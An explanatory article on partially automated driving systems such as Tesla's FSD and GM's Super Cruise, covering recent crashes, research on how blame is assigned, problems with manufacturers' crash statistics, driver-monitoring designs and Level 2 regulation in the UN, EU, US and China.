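Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on.

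When Digital Trends published *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and the California Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The agency said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility. It had not announced any charges, according to Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*.

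The driver's admission that he was asleep is easier to believe than his claim that FSD was on, because the admission incriminates him, while the claim shifts some of the blame to the car. He could also be mistaken about FSD. If it was off, the crash is a case of a driver falling asleep. If the logs confirm his account, investigators will need to explain why the car did not react to a closed road and why its monitoring did not stop a sleeping driver from continuing.

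Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer and a former head of Uber's self-driving division, was awake when his Tesla Model X crashed with his children in the back seat. His essay in *The Atlantic*, *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026), describes a Sunday drive on Bay Area streets he had driven hundreds of times. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* reports that the crash wrecked the car.

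Krikorian writes that he doesn't know exactly what the system was doing or why, so his account can't establish whether FSD would have hit the wall, whether his own steering caused the collision, or whether both contributed. But it shows why whether the driver took over before impact is a poor test of who caused a crash. A driver who takes over in the middle of a failed manoeuvre has to work out where the car is going while already steering it.

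He also objects that Tesla's logs tend to place legal responsibility on the driver. A Cybertruck's collision with an overpass barrier led to the same dispute. According to TechRadar, Musk cited logs showing that the driver had switched the system off four seconds before impact. The driver may have caused the crash, or may have noticed an error and failed to correct it. Investigators would need the video and steering data from before the switch-off to tell which.

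### How the public divides blame

Jurors bring intuitions about blame to such evidence. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested these intuitions with hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and the researchers varied which was a human and which was a machine.

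In some cases only one of the two drivers, human or machine, made a mistake, for example when the second driver overrode a safe course and steered into the pedestrian. Participants then mostly blamed the driver who had made the mistake. In other cases, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes in this way, participants blamed the machine less. This would apply to a Level 2 car that fails to detect a pedestrian while its driver fails to react. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore do too little to discipline makers of faulty automation, and suggested that national rules might be needed.

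In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues at Delft tested whether people consider how hard it is to supervise automation when they assign blame. Participants read descriptions of crashes involving partially automated cars, then judged how responsible the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer were and how able the driver was to avoid the crash. They recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most.

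The participants may have been blaming the driver for choosing to use the automation. That would matter to the dispute over fairness, but it would not make their judgments inconsistent. They were judging short descriptions of invented crashes. The Miami jurors, who heard witnesses and saw the company's marketing, also assigned the driver the larger share of the blame, but they then ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which could not have been predicted from either experiment.

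### What crash records leave out

Because investigators study crashes, they mostly see cases in which the driver failed to catch the car's error. Suppose drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors. The one they miss may lead to a death and a long report, while the other 999 leave at most a log entry that only the manufacturer can read. A series of such reports therefore doesn't show that supervising drivers are usually inattentive, nor does a low crash rate show that the car rarely errs.

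The number of crashes is uncertain. US manufacturers must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but according to the NTSB, no federal rule requires the systems to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often can't report these crashes properly. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of the FSD crashes it is investigating. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deaths from federal records so heavily redacted that the public can learn little about what happened.

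Plaintiffs may also struggle to get the data. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from McGee's car, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered it. Tesla denied hiding anything. A driver who cannot afford such an expert may never be able to show what the car detected.

### The makers' crash rates

Manufacturers have data on the trips without crashes that investigators don't examine, and they use it to argue that their systems are safe. For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot on and about one per 963,000 miles in Teslas without it (Fortune, 2026). Taken at face value, these figures mean that driving with Autopilot was about seven times safer.

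Drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer anyway. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every 500,000 miles on other roads. If highways account for 95% of the miles driven with the system on and 30% of the miles with it off, cars will average one crash per 3.0 million miles with it on and one per 680,000 with it off, making the system look more than four times safer. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

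Comparisons with the national average have further problems. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, while the national figures come from police reports, which include milder collisions. Teslas are also newer than the average American car. And drivers switch the automation off when they expect trouble, so some of the riskiest moments count as manual driving. Tesla partly accounts for this by including crashes within five seconds of a switch-off, while NHTSA used a 15-second window in its July letter.

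In October 2025, General Motors said that customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise with no reported crashes attributed to the system. That claim depends on how the company attributes crashes. If it blames every missed obstacle on the driver who should have been watching, a Level 2 system could be involved in many crashes and have none attributed to it.

A fair comparison would use the same cars on the same roads, with and without the system available, and count every crash of a given severity, whether the driver or the system was steering at the time. Manufacturers hold most of the data this requires and have not released enough for outsiders to make the comparison.

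## Designs and rules meant to keep the driver able to intervene

Manufacturers decide how a car checks its driver's attention, what it shows on the screen and where it will steer itself. Researchers have tested some of these design choices, mostly by recording what drivers do with their eyes and hands, because crashes are too rare to measure in a small study. A warning that makes drivers touch the wheel more often can therefore look effective even if it doesn't help them avoid a stopped lorry.

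### Wheel sensors and escalating warnings

Drivers tend to let go of the wheel when the car steers well, and wheel sensors are meant to prevent this. Mueller and colleagues describe the warnings in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that 14 people drove for a month:

| Stage | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a message and a flashing blue light | Nothing | Carries on |
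| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Carries on |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Carries on |
| 4 | Large red hands in the centre of the display | A continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip |

Warnings often start gently because a sudden alarm can annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. But a driver looking down at a phone may not see a silent icon on the centre screen. This silent first stage could last 15 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 460 metres.

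The sensor also measures turning force rather than touch, so drivers can get a reminder while holding the wheel. In the first week, they already had a hand on it at the start of 80% of the reminders. Drivers could also end reminders without looking at the road. They ended two-thirds of all reminders by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14% by turning a scroll wheel on it.

The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a silent reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Most of the drop came from drivers looking at the display, where the reminder appeared. Each silent reminder lasted about three seconds, but a reminder came roughly every three miles.

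Reminders brought drivers' hands back to the wheel. Drivers had no hands on it 48% of the time before a silent reminder and 35% afterwards. The time they spent on activities unrelated to driving fell much less, from 26% to 23%.

### How drivers adapted to the timing

Over the month, silent reminders became more common and louder warnings became less common. The table shows estimated rates per 1,000 miles driven with Autopilot on, and the number of lockouts.

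| Week | Silent reminders only | Warnings that escalated | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the sequence of reminders and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. By the fourth week, drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder did so about a second sooner than in the first week. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

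The researchers' further claim that drivers learned to respond faster is only partly true. Silent reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers with both hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to touch it in both the first week and the fourth.

Four of the 14 drivers caused all 16 lockouts, and one caused 12. Mueller and colleagues regard lockouts as an effective deterrent because lockouts became rarer. But the study had few drivers and no comparison group, so the decline could also mean that people had learned when to nudge the wheel. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the warnings began. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, which suggests that they had missed or misunderstood the message.

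Lockouts have side effects. A tired driver has to steer by hand for the rest of the trip, and a car that slows down in a lane with moving traffic may be hit from behind. Mueller and colleagues suggest that warnings should start earlier, escalate faster and become stricter with drivers who repeatedly ignore them. These recommendations still need testing.

### Cameras

Cabin cameras can detect a driver who holds the wheel while reading a phone. The Volvo track experiments provide some of the best evidence that gaze-based reminders improve attention. Long glances away from the road were common among drivers without reminders, but no one who received reminders and read a manual made one. The instructions also differed between these groups, so the reminders may not account for the whole improvement.

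The reminders did not stop drivers from watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to act.

Dark glasses can hide a driver's eyes from a monitoring camera, and some owners may dislike being filmed. A camera that misreads a driver's gaze will give false warnings. Drivers may also learn to avoid the warnings without watching the road, as they did by nudging the wheel.

Gaze checks are spreading beyond Level 2. The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules has adopted a regulation on systems that warn drivers who look away from the road for too long, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) listed 20 October 2026 as the regulation's expected start date. The regulation is based on an existing EU one.

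### Steering with the car

Drivers may avoid small corrections if steering switches off the lane centring. Cooperative steering lets them move the car within the lane while the automation stays on, for example to give a cyclist more room.

Nissan's ProPILOT Assist has a cooperative design, and its drivers received the fewest attention reminders in the IIHS survey of 604 regular users. *New IIHS study confirms what we suspected about Tesla's Autopilot*, an anonymous repost of a news article on trendingus.pages.dev, attributes this to the design. This is plausible, but drivers who often steer also apply the force that a wheel sensor detects, so fewer reminders may reflect more contact with the wheel rather than more attention to the road.

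The Delft simulator study offers more direct evidence because the same people drove in both steering modes and kept a larger safety margin when they shared the steering.

Cooperative steering can also add to mode confusion when drivers change cars. Drivers who can always feel the automation steering may find it harder to tell how much of the steering they are doing.

### Hands on the wheel or hands free

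Designers mainly disagree about whether drivers should stay physically involved or may let go of the wheel while a camera strictly monitors their eyes.

The main argument for making drivers hold the wheel is that it helps them correct steering errors. In an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, drivers corrected these errors better when the car made them hold the wheel. Hands-free drivers also have to reach for the wheel before they can steer. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers with both hands off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to touch it after a reminder began, and a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 94 metres in that time. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so the figure is not an emergency reaction time.

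Supporters of hands-free driving can argue that watching the road matters more than holding the wheel. On the Volvo track, drivers who had to hold the wheel did not crash less often or steer earlier than drivers who didn't have to, although the groups were too small to rule out a benefit.

Strict eye monitoring does not guarantee good judgement either. Super Cruise checks drivers' eyes with a camera, yet its users were the most likely of the three groups in the IIHS survey to think it safe to look away or text. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council argues that a driver facing the road may still be thinking about something else and be unprepared to prevent a crash.

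Holding the wheel seems to help when the car steers wrongly, and gaze checks help when the driver would otherwise be looking at a phone. Neither solves the problem of a driver who sees an obstacle and waits for the car to brake. A car that checks both hands and eyes would catch more lapses than one that checks only one, but drivers would lose much of the comfort that attracts them to hands-free systems.

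### Showing drivers what the car perceives

A display can show the driver whether the car has detected a hazard. If the screen shows an empty road where a lorry is parked, the driver has a reason to brake without waiting to see whether the car will. Paul reports in *Tesla's FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag* that version 15 of Tesla's software, which some customers received in November 2026, includes a new display of what the car detects and how it plans to proceed.

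Drivers have to look away from the road to compare it with the display. An object on the display also shows only that the car has detected something, not that it will respond correctly. Drivers may reasonably take over when an object is missing from the display, but they still need to be ready to intervene when it appears.

Sound lets drivers keep their eyes on the road. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Delft, describes simulator experiments in which drivers trusted and accepted automation more when it gave them information during the drive. Spoken or other audio information about the car's next manoeuvre was particularly effective. Higher trust is an improvement only if drivers trusted the car too little before. Announcing every lane change could make drivers more comfortable without helping them notice a bad lane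 change.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza and colleagues, 2025) studied 39 people riding as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. Specific explanations made them feel safer when the car perceived its surroundings accurately, but more anxious when the explanations revealed its errors. This anxiety is mostly unhelpful to a passenger who can do nothing, but some of it may be useful to a Level 2 driver, who should be worried if the car mistakes a cyclist for a signpost. The study did not test whether anxious people supervise better, and constant worry would probably tire drivers or lead them to switch the display off.

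### Showing who is driving

Clear signals address mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about whether the automation is on. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, who had used FSD for years, bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was on. His car veered into the oncoming lane and crashed. Because the automation was off, a camera that works only while it is on would not have warned him.

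A car can show its mode with a coloured light on the wheel, a distinct sound when automation ends, or separate controls for functions that drivers confuse. But a clear signal helps only if drivers understand it. Kim observed drivers on the road confused about mode changes, then asked people online which parts of the driving they thought they were doing after various interventions. No single understanding dominated. If one driver thinks braking switches off only the speed control and another thinks it switches off everything, the same signal may reassure both.

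Drivers would find it easier to switch between cars if all manufacturers used the same controls and symbols. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule on Level 2 systems, raises this idea in its introduction but leaves it to a future standard. Common controls and symbols are only a recommendation for now, and their effect on drivers is untested.

### Limiting where the system works

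Drivers may use automation where it performs poorly because nothing stops them. Manufacturers can prevent this by using maps, cameras and speed data to restrict the system to suitable roads and conditions. Super Cruise and BlueCruise already work hands-free only on mapped highways. Manufacturers can also cap the speed at which the system operates. After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB criticised Ford for letting BlueCruise run far above the speed limit in a work zone.

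Unlike a warning in the manual, a software limit works even if the driver hasn't read the manual. It can't remove every danger, because a stationary car may block even a mapped motorway. Limits can also create new dangers. If the car suddenly stops steering at the edge of the permitted area, a driver who doesn't notice may drift out of the lane.

Mueller and colleagues point out another drawback of restricting automation to motorways. These are the easiest roads for both people and automation, so drivers have the least to do there. The restriction should reduce the automation's errors, but drivers may also watch less closely for them.

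### Update notices and training

Software updates can change the car's weak points, so a useful notice would appear before the first drive with the new software and list the situations in which the car now behaves differently, including anything it does worse. UNECE's regulation requires an identification number for approved software, which helps authorities check what a car is running, but a driver cannot use it to find out whether the car still brakes late at a junction near home. Update notices are a sensible response to what owners report, but there is little evidence about whether drivers would read them or supervise the car differently as a result.

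Training is meant to correct drivers' wrong beliefs about what the car can do. But on the Volvo track, drivers who had attended a training session hit the rubbish bag about as often as those who had only read a short manual, though the groups were small. A driver can know that the car may miss obstacles without realizing that it is about to miss one.

The Tesla drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study also let go of the wheel increasingly often despite their training. Training that lets drivers practise with a silent failure, as participants did in the Delft simulator, might work better than instruction alone. The effect could fade, so researchers would have to test drivers months later.

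Training can work only if drivers do it. UNECE's regulation sets requirements for the educational material that manufacturers provide, but states that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers review and understand the material.

### Product names

A system's name can mislead buyers before they have driven the car. IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems without identifying the manufacturers. Nearly half (48%) thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names, including "Super Cruise", which did allow hands-free driving. Digital Trends reported that Tesla rejected the finding and said its own research had produced completely different results.

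The survey shows that names affect expectations, but not that they change how owners drive, since owners also learn from the car, the dealer and other drivers. Changing a name is cheap and has few disadvantages, but the rest of the marketing has to match. According to Carscoops, Tesla reposted a customer's testimonial that FSD let him travel freely despite his cerebral palsy, and called the system "a guardian angel". Such a message may encourage people to buy the car because they find driving difficult, although the system requires a driver who can take over at any moment.

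### Evidence about crashes

Drivers who watch the road more or keep their hands on the wheel more do not necessarily crash less. Automatic emergency braking reduces crashes, but it does not help the driver supervise the automation. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash and insurance data for Nissan and BMW cars and found little sign that adding partial automation reduced crashes further.

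Tesla claims larger benefits. According to figures reported by ecomento, severe crashes in 2025 were 45% less frequent with FSD (Supervised) than in manual driving on motorways and 50% less frequent in cities, while events caused by driver fatigue on motorways were 67% less frequent. The comparisons are Tesla's own, and they cannot show whether the camera, the warnings or the automated driving made the difference, because they cover the system as a whole.

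Researchers would need a great deal of driving to test whether one measure prevents crashes. Suppose cars using a Level 2 system have one serious crash per 3 million miles, and a stricter warning would prevent a fifth of those crashes. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would need about 350 crashes in the group without the stricter warning, or roughly 1 billion miles in each group. The 14 drivers in the attention-reminder study covered 12,161 miles. Only manufacturers have enough cars, and they could run a fair test by sending a new warning to a randomly chosen half of them before the rest.

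### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 came into force on 22 September 2024. Countries that apply it, including those in the EU, use it to approve Level 2 systems (called "driver control assistance systems" in the regulation) before sale. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible whether the car or the driver starts a manoeuvre.

The car must monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, and warn a driver who seems to have stopped supervising. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop. Manufacturers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale.

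UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that better systems make drivers more trusting and less watchful, and that monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about the road. It still expects drivers to make up for the system's limits. For example, cars must be designed to follow national traffic rules when they start a manoeuvre themselves, but UNECE accepts that this may not always be possible because the rules vary and are complex, and it expects drivers to stay involved to compensate.

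A car "shall" meet some requirements in every relevant test, but only "shall aim to" meet others, which may not always be achievable. The introduction uses the weaker wording for preventing foreseeable misuse. It also advises against marketing terms that national authorities have deemed misleading.

Amendments have since let cars do more without the driver's input. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises a December 2024 proposal, since adopted, that allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip requests to hold the wheel. A UN working party endorsed further amendments in January 2026. According to ETSC, these let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads.

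According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the amendments' stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest, warning that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring these systems too close to full automation. The amendments passed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

Where drivers may take their hands off the wheel also depends on how the rules define a motorway. An April 2026 proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. In May, another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs defined these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a barrier or other physical separation from oncoming traffic. Junctions, railway crossings and pedestrian crossings at road level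 would not be allowed.

The UN also adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, effective January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules do not remove a Level 2 driver's duty to supervise the car.

### The European decision on Tesla's system

According to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026), the Netherlands approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not comply with existing rules.

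The Commission's agenda for 15 December allots 30 minutes to EU-wide approval and a possible vote, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). The twelve countries that already permit the system have 28.6% of the EU's population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, just short of the required 15 countries and 65%. Countries that permit the system at home don't have to vote for it.

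Speeding is one of the main objections to Tesla's system. Ecomento's *EU-Abstimmung über Teslas autonomes Fahren wurde verschoben* (2026) notes that Sweden and other countries raised it, though drivers remain responsible for obeying the limit wherever the system is approved. Paul reports that Tesla accepted in September that the car may exceed limits by up to 10%, and that a Belgian advocacy group had earlier recorded speeds up to 50% over. A driver who has to correct the speed repeatedly will stay involved, but he is also compensating for speeding that designers could limit in software.

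### Safety ratings

Ratings have no legal force, but they influence manufacturers through their customers. IIHS began rating the safeguards in partially automated systems in March 2024. To earn the top rating, a system must monitor both the driver's hands and gaze, escalate its warnings quickly, and lock out drivers who do not respond. It must also require the driver to start or confirm lane changes, which the UN rules, as amended, no longer require. Of the first 14 systems it tested, IIHS rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

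Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, has graded assisted driving since 2020 on how well the car helps the driver, keeps the driver engaged, and copes in an emergency. In the first round, the Tesla Model 3 scored very well for technical assistance but was graded only "moderate" overall because it did much less to keep the driver engaged.

Both programmes give higher grades to cars with features that experts believe will keep drivers attentive, so a high grade does not prove that owners of the car crash less.

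### Recalls and marketing rules in the United States

The United States has no federal approval process like the European one; manufacturers certify their own cars instead. NHTSA's guidance on designing driver-assistance interfaces dates from 2016, and Mueller and colleagues call for new guidance on how to bring drivers' attention back.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles after NHTSA found that Autopilot did not do enough to prevent misuse, according to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. Tesla added controls and warnings through a software update, but NHTSA opened a review of the update in April 2024 after crashes in cars that had received it. A recall can change warnings in millions of cars within weeks, but regulators still have to check whether drivers behave differently.

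California regulates the marketing separately. In December 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with its use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The department announced in February 2026 that Tesla had changed its marketing and would avoid a suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state.

### China's rules

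China has acted on system names, software updates and driver monitoring together. In February 2025, regulators told manufacturers to report software updates to the authorities before sending them to cars. In April, weeks after a fatal motorway crash involving a Xiaomi SU7 with driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise Level 2 systems as autonomous and not to test unfinished features on customers.

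In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, proposed to take effect on 1 January 2027. It would require cars to check that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The draft also included tests of how the system handles hazards, so manufacturers could not meet the standard by adding stricter warnings alone.
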